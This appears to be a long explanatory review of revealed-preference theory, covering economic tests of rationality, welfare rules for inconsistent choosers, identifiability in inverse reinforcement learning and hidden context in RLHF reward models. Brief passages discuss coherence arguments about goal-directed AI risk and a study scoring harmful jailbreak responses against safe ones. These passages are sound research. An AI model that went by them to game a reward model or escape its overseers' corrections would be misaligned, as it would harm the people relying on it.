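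If the restaurant can change, even switches in consecutive weeks are possible. Suppose Mia and Tom each go only if they think the restaurant is more than 50 percent likely to be good. In the first week, Mia's probability is 60 percent and Tom's is 40 percent, so only Mia goes. The chef then leaves, and both think there is only a 20 percent chance that the replacement is good. A favorable review raises Mia's probability to 30 percent and Tom's to 70 percent, so only Tom goes in the second week. An analyst can explain any series of choices by supposing a new chef and a new review every week.

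The table shows how often Mia and Tom's choices would fit each theory if they both decided by tossing a coin:

| Theory | Two weeks | Ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information | 88% | 11% |
| Separate news that points the same way, unchanging restaurant | 88% | 35% |
| Separate news that points the same way, changing restaurant | 100% | 100% |

Deb and Renou also give an example in which a recorded label helps. Two employers decide which of six applicants to interview. They agree on four, but only the first invites one of the men, and only the second invites one of the women. Shared beliefs can't explain this if each employer has a single threshold, but they can if each has one threshold for men and another for women. The second employer would then be stricter with men than the first, and less strict with women. Deb and Renou call this suggestive evidence that the employers' tastes discriminate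 by sex. But with three applicants of each sex, two employers tossing coins would fit the theory with separate thresholds 52 percent of the time, so we would need many more applications to learn much.

### Rational stories told afterward

Behavioral economists have long complained that economists protect rationality by adding assumptions after each awkward finding. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman argued that such assumptions keep violations from counting against the theory. The same year, Herbert Simon argued in *Rationality in Psychology and Economics* that economists' conclusions come mostly from extra, often untested assumptions about what people want and believe, and little from the assumption that people maximize utility. On this view, a rational explanation that an economist invents after seeing people's choices doesn't predict anything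 new.

This criticism applies to the story about the changing restaurant, because it fits every possible series of choices. It applies less to the learning account of the compromise effect, which predicted when the effect should disappear, something the experiments above could test. Dean, Enke and colleagues (2026) also make predictions that could fail in *Reference Points as Information*. They suppose that someone who is unsure how much they would enjoy a new salary can still tell whether it is better than their current one. Such comparisons produce many of the effects that economists usually attribute to loss aversion. But they should not influence people who know exactly how much each option is worth to them, and they should influence people more when they are less sure. Dean and colleagues accept that people may also have preferences that really depend on a reference point, and they leave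 measuring how much each explanation contributes to future research.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended standard economics in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). In their view, economic models are about choices, and utility is a way to organize data on choices, not a description of what happens in the mind. Psychological evidence therefore can't refute these models. If people's choices contradict a model, economists should look for another model that fits those choices.

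Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel give the example of American tourists in London who sometimes look left and step into the road, even though they know that the traffic comes from the right. They call this a mistake. Gul and Pesendorfer reply that an economist can treat it as a limit on what the tourists are able to do, so that looking right isn't really among their options.

This reply answers the objection that a rational story is psychologically unrealistic, but not the objection that it is empty. Economists who decide after the fact which options a person could really choose can explain any choice, just as they can when norms are unrestricted. A model that fits everything organizes choices no better than a list of them would. So even if economics is only about choices, its models have to rule some of them out.

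### Recording the frame without adding it to utility

We can also record the frame without deciding why it matters, as Salant and Rubinstein do. Bernheim and Rangel independently proposed a similar approach in 2009 for judging what makes people better off. Bouacida and Martin (2020) explain in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* that both approaches assume a frame can affect what people choose but not how much they benefit from what they choose.

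Bernheim and Rangel count option x as better than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Bouacida and Martin also require that the person sometimes choose x when y is available, so that two options that never appear together aren't each ranked above the other.

The diner chose salmon over steak, but switched to steak when the menu also offered snails and frog's legs. The rule doesn't rank salmon against steak, because the diner chose each of them when the other was available. It does rank steak above snails and frog's legs. It therefore rules out snails and frog's legs on the long menu, but doesn't determine the choice between salmon and steak.

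The rule can't conflict with the choices used to construct it. If the diner chose steak from a menu, nothing else on that menu can count as better than steak. So we can't test the rule by checking how often it fits these choices, but we can check how many pairs of options it ranks. If people's choices conflict too often, it might rank hardly any.

### How often the advice is definite

Bouacida and Martin tested this on two data sets. In the first, from an experiment by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, 102 students chose payment plans from every possible menu. The second contained ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. The choices of 53 percent of the students and all the shoppers contained revealed preference cycles.

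They also tested a more cautious rule, Hiroki Nishimura's *transitive core*. It keeps a ranking of x above y only if the person also ranks x above everything ranked below y, and y below everything ranked above x.

The table gives results for people whose choices were inconsistent. The index is Selten's predictive success, where the area is the share of the menu that the rule leaves open. Neither rule excludes an option that the person chose, so the index measures only how definite the advice is.

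| | Students | Shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Options left per menu, Bernheim and Rangel's rule | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Options left per menu, transitive core | 1.38 | 1.60 |
| Index, Bernheim and Rangel's rule | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Index, transitive core | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Highest possible index | 0.58 | 0.96 |

Both rules usually leave only one or two options, even for inconsistent people. The students' index has a low maximum because their menus were short. On a menu of two plans, for example, a single best plan is still half the menu.

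Four plans make 11 menus of two or more, and the index reaches its maximum of 0.58 when Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves only one plan on each menu. If someone chose at random from all 11 menus, the rule would leave 1.93 plans per menu on average, and the index would be 0.22. The inconsistent students averaged 0.46, about twice that, so their choices were fairly orderly despite the cycles.

The rules work well partly because many conflicts don't affect the advice. Suppose someone always prefers A to B and C but chooses inconsistently between B and C. The rules still recommend only A among the three. If the person instead preferred both B and C to A, the rules would leave both B and C as recommendations. Bouacida and Martin found that the number of direct conflicts and the quality of the options involved explained 99 percent of the variation in how definite Bernheim and Rangel's advice was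 for the students. For the shoppers, the figure was 65 percent after allowing for gaps in their data.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule can give definite advice that is still incoherent. For 19 percent of the shoppers, it ranked some baskets in a cycle. This can't happen if we observe choices from every possible menu, as in the experiment, but nobody has such complete grocery data. The transitive core never produced a cycle in either dataset, which is an advantage of its extra caution.

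### Deciding which frames to discard

Bernheim and Rangel also let the analyst ignore choices made under frames that shouldn't count when judging what is good for someone. For example, we might ignore what the tourists in London do when they forget which way to look. But someone has to decide which frames to discard, and the advice can depend entirely on that decision. Steak is better than salmon if we ignore the diner's choice from the short menu, but the ranking reverses if we ignore the choice from the long menu instead.

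Gul and Pesendorfer warned in 2009 about making such exclusions ad hoc. Bouacida and Martin count every choice, and point out that exclusions would only make the advice more definite. This also makes exclusions risky, because an analyst can remove every conflict by discarding enough choices, just as by adding enough labels.

These rules were meant to work without our knowing why the frame matters, but we often need to know that to decide which choices to discard. If people learn about the market from seeing the $469.99 camera, we should probably trust their choices from three cameras more than their choices from two. If the camera only makes them avoid extremes, we might trust their choices from two more. If we keep both sets of choices, the rule can't rank the two cheaper cameras for someone who switches between them.

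Beauchamp and colleagues kept all the choices and estimated the effect of the frame. They randomly assigned participants to five versions of the lists, with the same first and last alternatives but different ones in between. When they ignored people's tendency to switch near the middle of a list, participants appeared to seek risk over losses with some versions and avoid it with others. When they added a penalty for switching far from the middle, their estimates of attitudes to risk and loss were similar in all five. Random assignment lets them measure this tendency instead of choosing whatever value makes the choices consistent. But they still have to assume that people have stable underlying preferences and that the tendency isn't one of them.

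## Learning rewards when history and planning errors are left free

Computer scientists face the problem of revealed preference when they want a machine to learn what people are trying to do by watching them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each state of the world. The machine then learns by trial and error a *policy*, a rule that specifies an action for every state, to collect the highest total reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, works backward from a person's policy to a reward function that would explain it. This is useful when nobody knows how to write the reward function, as with driving a car or scrambling an egg.

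In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that economists had been working on nearly the same mathematical problem since the 1980s. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is at Google Maps. Researchers there used 110 million trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

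Both fields have to assume something about what the reward can depend on and how well people pursue it, because an analyst who leaves either one open can explain any behavior.

### Utility over whole histories

Some writers on AI risk have argued that a highly intelligent system would have to maximize expected utility, since otherwise it would waste resources by its own standards, and that it would therefore pursue goals that could conflict with ours. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes the AI researcher Rohin Shah's objection that maximizing expected utility doesn't imply having a goal in the ordinary sense, because every possible behavior maximizes some utility function.

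To construct this function, let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. Set U(h, a) to 1 if a is what the agent does after h, and to 0 otherwise. The agent then scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score. A robot that lies on the floor twitching at random maximizes its function perfectly. (If the robot might twitch itself off a table and break, it could score more by deviating once and surviving longer. We can prevent this by setting its utility to 0 forever after the first deviation.)

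This has the same effect as giving each tea and coffee purchase its own label, because no history occurs twice. Schwarz considers it harmless for a theory of rationality to be compatible with any behavior in this way. Shah used the same point to show that an argument about dangerous AI needs a further premise about what the AI wants.

The construction is less powerful if we can find out what the robot would do in situations that never arise. Suppose we could offer it pairs of complete histories of the world. If it chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, it would have no utility function over histories. But these offers are imaginary, like some of Maurice's choices between staying home and mountaineering. Knowing which action the robot would take after every possible history wouldn't rule out a utility function, because U already accounts for all those actions.

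Another reply is that simple utility functions are more plausible than enormous lists. With two possible actions at each step, there are more than a million histories of 20 steps, and U needs an entry for each. The post *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* compares two programs that predict the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world, works out the consequences of each movement, and picks the movement with the highest utility. The second program is longer and predicts no better. The post therefore suggests calling a system goal-directed only if the shortest program that predicts it well treats it as maximizing something, or if we predict it best by treating it that way. A chess program qualifies, because we can predict its moves by asking what would help it win.

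Shah answered that many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing a goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to defining goals by what a particular person finds easiest to predict. It is weaker against the definition based on the shortest program, which doesn't depend on how much the observer knows about laptops.

Grace replies that coherence can make some behavior more likely even if it rules nothing out. In one example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that seems worse than the original. We could suppose the program wanted exactly this series of purchases, but if it actually contains preferences for money and for better memberships, and weighs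 them inconsistently, it is wasting money by its own standards. The program or its makers then have a reason to fix the inconsistency, and the program's behavior will change.

Grace expects such a fix to make the program's existing preferences more consistent, and only rarely to produce a preference for one particular series of twitches. This is an empirical prediction that could turn out to be false, but to test it we would have to identify the preferences inside the program separately from its behavior. Grace also doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that it hasn't made humans coherent.

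### Rewards without memory

Limiting what the reward may depend on also restores some content. A *Markov reward* depends on the current state and action but not on how the agent got there. It can still explain any single policy, by giving 1 to the policy's action in each state and 0 to every other action. But it can't express some tasks that several policies would satisfy. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

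A smaller version needs only two rooms. A robot passes through the kitchen and then the living room, turning left or right in each, and we want it to turn the same way both times. Let the rewards for left and right be L₁ and R₁ in the kitchen, and L₂ and R₂ in the living room. The totals L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂ must then each be higher than both L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. This is impossible, because the first two totals add up to the same number as the last two.

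The robot has four policies, which make 15 possible sets of acceptable ones. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a Markov reward can make exactly the policies in a set optimal only if the set can be defined by listing the allowed actions in each state separately. Each room has three possible lists (left, right, or either), so only 9 of the 15 sets qualify. With a third room, 27 of 255 qualify, so Selten's area, the share of possible sets that qualify, falls from 60 to 11 percent. If every acceptable policy must beat every unacceptable one but the acceptable ones need not tie, 13 of the 15 two-room sets qualify. The exceptions are "turn the same way" and "turn opposite ways."

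Now suppose the robot remembers its first turn. The living room splits into two states, "living room after a left" and "living room after a right," just as the diner's steak split into two dishes. We can reward a left turn in one and a right turn in the other, which expresses the task. But the last reward can now depend on the robot's whole route, so we can give the four routes any values we like, and all 15 sets of routes qualify. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also finds that *reward machines*, which add limited memory to the reward, can rank policies in ways that no Markov reward can.

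But a reward that depends on history can take into account only what actually happened. Suppose the robot starts each day in one of the two rooms at random and never sees the other. Its history for the day contains only one turn, so no reward based on that history can favor robots that would turn the same way in both rooms. Similarly, Abel and colleagues point out that no reward can distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. They leave rewards that depend on history to future work.

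Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the 200 sets they drew, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. Requiring the same reward in every environment therefore rules out more behavior.

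### What a competent agent's behavior leaves open

Several rewards can explain the same behavior, even when the reward is Markov and the agent pursues it well. Suppose someone usually drives to a café in the morning and orders coffee. The drive may be worth −1 and the coffee 3, or the drive may be worth 3 and the coffee −1. Either way, the trip is worth 2, which is better than staying home for 0. But if the café closes, the person will usually stay home under the first reward and usually go for a drive anyway under the second.

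Researchers usually assume *noisy rationality*, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so people make more mistakes when the options are close. For such an agent, we can pick any number h for each state and add

β × h(next state) − h(current state)

to the reward without changing the policy, where β is the discount factor. In the café example, β is 1 and h is 4 at the café and 0 elsewhere. This raises the value of the drive by 4 and lowers the value of everything the person can do at the café by 4. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behavior alone can never identify the reward more precisely than this. With 10 states and four actions, for example, there are 40 rewards to find, but the policy provides only 30 independent probabilities. The ten values of h make up the difference.

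In an extreme example from Rawat and Rust, the analyst sets each action's reward equal to the logarithm of its probability. If someone takes the bus 90 percent of the time and otherwise walks, the reward is −0.11 for the bus and −2.30 for walking. Like Shah's construction for fixed behavior, this reward fits any policy perfectly, even when the behavior is random.

The usual solution is to assume that we know the reward for one action in each state. If leaving the café without ordering is worth 0, we can infer from how often the person leaves that the coffee is worth 3, and then from how often they stay home that the drive is worth −1. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also adds a constraint to select one reward from all those that fit. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialized fiction readers that assumed those who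 quit get a reward of 0 from then on. They warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though they fit the behavior perfectly.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes favoring rewards with a simple structure, such as *sparse* ones, which are 0 in most places. Sparsity alone doesn't settle the café example. If staying home is worth 0, three different rewards fit with only two nonzero values each:

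| Drive | Coffee | Leaving without ordering |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 |

More data can help instead. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two environments identifies the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two environments. In our example, we could watch what the person does after the café closes.

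We may not need the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies players who respond to each other, where the observed behavior may not be enough to recover a player's reward. The goal is instead to find a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses, though even this can be impossible if we observe only one pair of policies.

### Leaving the mistakes free

These solutions assume that people pursue their rewards competently apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and bad habits. We see only the policy, and have to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

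Suppose a smoker lights a cigarette every morning. Each row of this table explains that perfectly:

| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best action | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the worst action | −1 | 0 |
| Smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

The first smoker wants to smoke. The second hates smoking and always does the worst thing possible, like Rubinstein and Salant's person who minimizes their own happiness. The third has a fixed habit and no preferences. Any reward fits if we combine it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy.

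Watching the smoker for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state. New environments don't help either, although they did in the café example. If the price of cigarettes doubles and a rational smoker quits, an anti-rational smoker with the opposite rewards quits too, because reversing both the planner and the reward always cancels out. A smoker acting out of habit could also quit, if the habit is to smoke only when cigarettes are cheap. Even the fall in smoking after US states announced tax increases doesn't rule out a habit, unless we assume that habits can't respond to news.

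This matters for a machine that acts on what it infers. Suppose it must either buy cigarettes for the smoker or hide them. The right choice is worth 1 to the smoker and the wrong one −1. If the machine can't tell which is right, either choice could leave the smoker 2 worse off than the other. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, in general, no policy can guarantee a loss of less than half the maximum.

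### Why simplicity doesn't help

Preferring simple explanations does little to rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and reward. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Given that description, we need only a few more lines to write any of the three explanations in the table, so all three are close to the shortest possible.

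The correct explanation also has an opposite of nearly the same length, formed by reversing both its planner and its reward. So even if we could exclude the three trivial explanations, we could not use simplicity to determine whether the smoker likes or hates smoking.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but have not proved, that the correct explanation is probably longer than the trivial ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include the size of each effect. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices in the Allais paradox were rational. The answers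 differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing arguments.

Their results also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is just "0" and every other explanation is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming that the operations they use, such as reversing a reward, take little code.

But even a little extra code can matter if we convert code length into probability. The usual method halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so if reversing the planner and reward took ten extra bits, the reversed explanation would be about 1,000 times less likely than the original. We would still have no reason to trust that result, because the reversed explanation might be shorter in another, equally reasonable programming language.

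### Normative assumptions

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share some assumptions that we didn't learn from observing behavior. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, include beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

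Noisy rationality is a normative assumption. If someone smokes on 90 percent of mornings, and the choice affects nothing later, the assumption implies that smoking is worth 2.2 more to them than not smoking (the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1). It rules out in advance that the smoker is anti-rational or has no preferences. It also makes us mistake systematic errors for preferences. If a driver takes the wrong exit out of habit on eight of ten trips, we would infer that the driver prefers that exit by 1.4.

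Researchers can allow for particular kinds of mistakes instead. Rawat and Rust describe a 2020 model by Hoiles and colleagues in which attention is costly, so people sometimes choose badly because they haven't looked closely. Choices can contradict this model, because an analyst can check whether any reward and attention cost would make them consistent with it. Armstrong and Mindermann point to another approach, in which a flexible planner starts noisily rational and adapts to fit an agent's systematic errors.

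We can also study mistakes where we already know the reward. In 2025, Axel Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game when they serve. They then estimated what the servers believed about their chances with different serves, and attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs. In principle, we could measure people's mistakes in such tasks and correct for them when inferring what they want elsewhere. But that requires another normative assumption, that people make the same kinds of mistakes in tennis as in deciding whether to smoke.

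Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring rewards from people who don't optimize well. They point out that the program AlphaZero beats every human at chess, so humans can't be perfect optimizers. If we inferred rewards by assuming they were, we would conclude that players who blunder want to lose.

### How much this matters in practice

A machine can predict behavior without the correct explanation, because every compatible pair of planner and reward gives the same predictions. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues modeled the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers and correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of paths in held-out data. Reversing both the drivers' rewards and their planner would have given the same predictions, so the model's accuracy is not evidence against the reversed explanation.

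The explanation matters more when a machine has to act in a new environment or do better than the people it learned from. In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues trained simulated four-legged "ants" by two methods and then disabled two of the legs. The ant failed completely when the method had mixed the reward up with how the original body moved, but it learned to crawl when the method was designed to separate them. Both methods assume that the demonstrator is competent, so the experiment is about the ambiguity in the café example, not the one in the smoking example.

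We can reasonably assume that drivers are fairly competent at planning routes and would rather arrive sooner, and the improvement at Google Maps suggests that this assumption works well enough. But economists disagree about which planner describes smokers, so a machine would have to assume something like Becker and Murphy's planner or Gruber and Kőszegi's before it could work out whether to help someone smoke less.

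## Several hidden rankings behind inconsistent comparisons

Choices can also contradict each other because they came from more than one ranking. A household may shop by Ann's tastes one week and Bob's the next, and a company may train a chatbot on ratings from hundreds of people without recording who gave each one. The added variable then identifies which ranking produced each choice. If nobody recorded it, the analyst has to infer both the rankings and when each one applied.

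### How many rankings are enough

Kalai and colleagues give a short proof that N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any choice function on N options. They take an option b that the person didn't pick from the full menu. For each of the other N − 1 options, they write a ranking with that option first and b second. If the person picked something other than b from a menu, the ranking headed by that option explains the pick. If the person picked b, the menu must have lacked some other option, and the ranking headed by that missing option explains the pick because b is the highest-ranked option available.

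With three options, two rankings therefore fit all 24 choice functions, so an analyst who allows two rankings can explain any choices. With twenty options, two rankings rule out much more, since they can explain at most two picks from any menu, the top available option in each ranking. Someone choosing at random from a menu of ten would pick one of those at most a fifth of the time, and twenty options make over a million menus. The analyst may choose the rankings after seeing the choices, but there are far too few pairs of rankings for any of them to be likely to fit random choices across all the menus.

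The smallest set of rankings may still be the wrong explanation. Kalai and colleagues show that explaining the choices of Sen's polite guest, who takes the second-largest slice, requires log₂ N rankings for N slices, rounded up, which is two for four slices and five for twenty. Call the four slices z, y, x and w, from largest to smallest. The rankings y, z, w, x and x, w, z, y account for the guest's choice from every plate, but neither reflects manners. Kalai and colleagues agree with Sen that if we know the guest worries about seeming greedy, we should add that to the description of the slices. They offer their count for cases where the analyst knows nothing about the context.

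Some simple rules take a huge number of rankings to explain. If a voter always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale, explaining the choices among 10,000 candidates would take more than 9,400 rankings, almost as many as for arbitrary behavior. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this voter balances two opposed considerations, whereas their method applies only one ranking to each menu. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies people who combine several utility functions on every menu. Under one assumption about how people combine these functions, five "reasons" are generally enough to explain each "mistake," so an explanation that needs that many is not very informative.

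Counting rankings is useless if the data contain only choices from pairs. Any such choice agrees with either a given ranking or its exact reverse, so two hidden rankings are enough for any number of options. To rule anything out, the analyst has to restrict the index, usually by assuming that the probability of each ranking applying doesn't depend on which pair is offered.

This restriction can be tested. For any three options, consider how often A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Every ranking agrees with one or two of these results, so the three shares must add up to between 1 and 2. If the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are equally common, each share is 2/3 and the total is exactly 2. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785, in which consistent voters produce a majority cycle. If each share were 0.8, the total would be 2.4, which no mixture of rankings can produce.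 Three shares drawn at random stay within the limits two thirds of the time, so the area of this theory is 2/3 for three options.

### Training a chatbot on pairs

Developers often train chatbots by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use the answers to fit a *reward model*, which scores each response, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that developers also penalize the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behavior, so that it doesn't exploit errors in the scores.

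The scores usually come from the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability that a rater chooses response a over response b is

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

This is noisy rationality with two options. A response that scores one point higher wins 73 percent of the time, and one that scores three points higher wins 95 percent. The developer finds the scores that make the raters' choices most likely. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model but keep this formula.

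The formula gives each response a single score, as if all raters had the same ranking and differed only by chance. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when this is false. It writes utility as u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the *hidden context*, meaning anything that affected the rating but is missing from the training data. This could include the rater's identity, the day of the week, the instructions the rater was following, or random errors in judgment.

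### What the scores measure

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a learner that ignores z ranks responses by their *Borda count*, which is a response's average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often. At the best fit, the formula's predicted number of wins for each response equals the actual number. Higher scores mean more predicted wins, so the scores rank the responses by average win rate.

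This order can differ from what most raters want. Suppose three of five raters rank the responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Response A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each of the others, so its average is 60 percent. Response B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its average is 70 percent. The learner gives B the highest score, although most raters prefer A. Without C in the data, A would have come first.

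Raters can exploit this by lying. If the three who like A best claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 and C's rises to 50, so A comes first with 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known about this weakness in the Borda count, an old voting rule.

The learner also doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of whom have high incomes. Suppose information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for poorer students, is worth 10 to the 20 percent who could use it and −1 to everyone else. On average it is worth 1.2, but it loses 80 percent of its comparisons with other content, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. More data would not help, because people give the same answers whether the information is worth 10 to them or 2. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method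 can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone.

If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, and the noise isn't too unusual, the learned order matches average utility. The two can differ when hidden context favors some responses over others.

### An experiment with two kinds of instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this effect in a public set of ratings. Half the comparisons were about which response was more helpful, and half were about which was less harmful. They trained reward models on each half and on the combined data, without including which instructions each rater had followed in the combined data. They tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test paired a harmful response with a safe one.

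| Reward model | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness ratings only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, judged by the low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show the proposed remedy, which estimates a range of possible scores for each response. A response that is helpful but harmful should have a wide range, because it does well under one set of instructions and badly under the other. Judging responses by the low end of the range more than halved the share of harmful responses that came out ahead. Estimating the range without using it did worse than the standard method, so the improvement came from judging by the low end.

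They also calculated what share of the variation in scores came from the responses rather than from hidden context. One version of the method gave 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings, 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings and 0.53 for both together. The drop correctly indicates that something is missing from the combined data. But a second version gave 0.53 for the harmlessness ratings alone, so the share depends on the method, and we can't tell from a single figure whether a data set mixes two objectives.

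A range of scores for each response also doesn't record who held which view. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, show why this matters for a robot that passes through several states. Suppose the first of two equally large groups values states A and B at 1 and C at 0, while the second group has the opposite values. A route through A and B gives the first group 2 and the second group 0, while a route through B and C gives each group 1. Separate ranges for the three states can't distinguish these routes, because each state is worth 1 to half the people and 0 to the rest.

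Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues therefore learn a set of complete reward functions. They start with many candidates and go through the recorded comparisons in a random order. At each comparison, they discard the candidates that disagree with it, unless that would discard all that remain. Different orders favor different survivors. The researchers prove that, without noise, the best policy for each group is *Pareto optimal*, meaning here that it satisfies a combination of comparisons that no rival fully matches. But the theorem doesn't imply that every survivor represents a real group of people.

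### Telling raters apart

Anonymous pairwise comparisons may not contain enough information to identify hidden types of rater. Raheja and Pochhi report that they can't, and that identifying these types requires rankings of three or more responses. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) credits Chidambaram and colleagues (2025) with showing that binary feedback generally isn't enough.

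The three pairwise shares among three responses are not enough, in general, to determine what share of raters holds each ranking, because the shares of the six possible rankings contain five free numbers. Suppose half the raters rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if the raters were divided equally among all six rankings. Asking each rater to rank all three responses would distinguish the two populations, because B is always in the middle in the first and only a third of the time in the second.

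Rankings of three responses can't settle every case either. Raters with no stable opinions, who order the responses at random each time, would produce the same distribution of rankings as a population divided equally among all six possible orders. To distinguish the two, we have to ask the same person twice.

Saravanan and colleagues separate lasting disagreement between raters from passing noise, and both from cases where a rater has no preference but has to choose anyway. If raters split 50–50 on a pair of responses, they could be two firmly opposed camps, people whose choices waver, or people who consider the responses equal. On the paper's scale, where two equal and firmly opposed camps score 1, lasting disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 1. For a 70–30 split, it could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.84, and up to 60 percent of raters could have had no preference.

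Asking raters the same question again shows how much of their disagreement is lasting. If raters are split evenly between two opposed camps, two raters picked at random disagree half the time, but each rater gives the same answer when asked again. Raters who waver disagree with themselves as often as with each other. Lasting disagreement is twice the difference between the rate at which raters disagree with each other and the rate at which they disagree with themselves, so it is 1 for the opposed camps and 0 for the waverers. Letting raters abstain shows how many had no preference, and the two changes together identify all three quantities. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this only in simulations, where repeated answers were independent. Real raters may remember their first answers, which would make their opinions look firmer than they are.

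*Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about economic choices. An analyst who observes people on three occasions can generally recover both the share of each hidden type and how the types randomize.

What a developer should do next depends on why the comparisons are inconsistent. Averaging the answers makes sense if people waver, but opposed camps may need different chatbots, and people with no preference may need a better question. If the data doesn't record who made each comparison, no analysis of it can choose reliably among these options.

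### Several rankings inside one model

When language models compare options, their answers often form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose that a single model can contain several consistent rankings and use a different one each time it answers.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters on four tasks. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items and therefore 1,225 pairs. The researchers asked about every pair repeatedly, using four wordings and both orders, and labeled the two options with random letters.

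They first tested whether one ranking plus noise could explain the answers. If each item has a fixed score plus independent noise from the same distribution, the choices must satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. This means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, the share of times A beats C must be at least as large as the larger of those two shares. Three random shares satisfy this condition a quarter of the time, compared with two thirds of the time for shares produced by a mixture of rankings.

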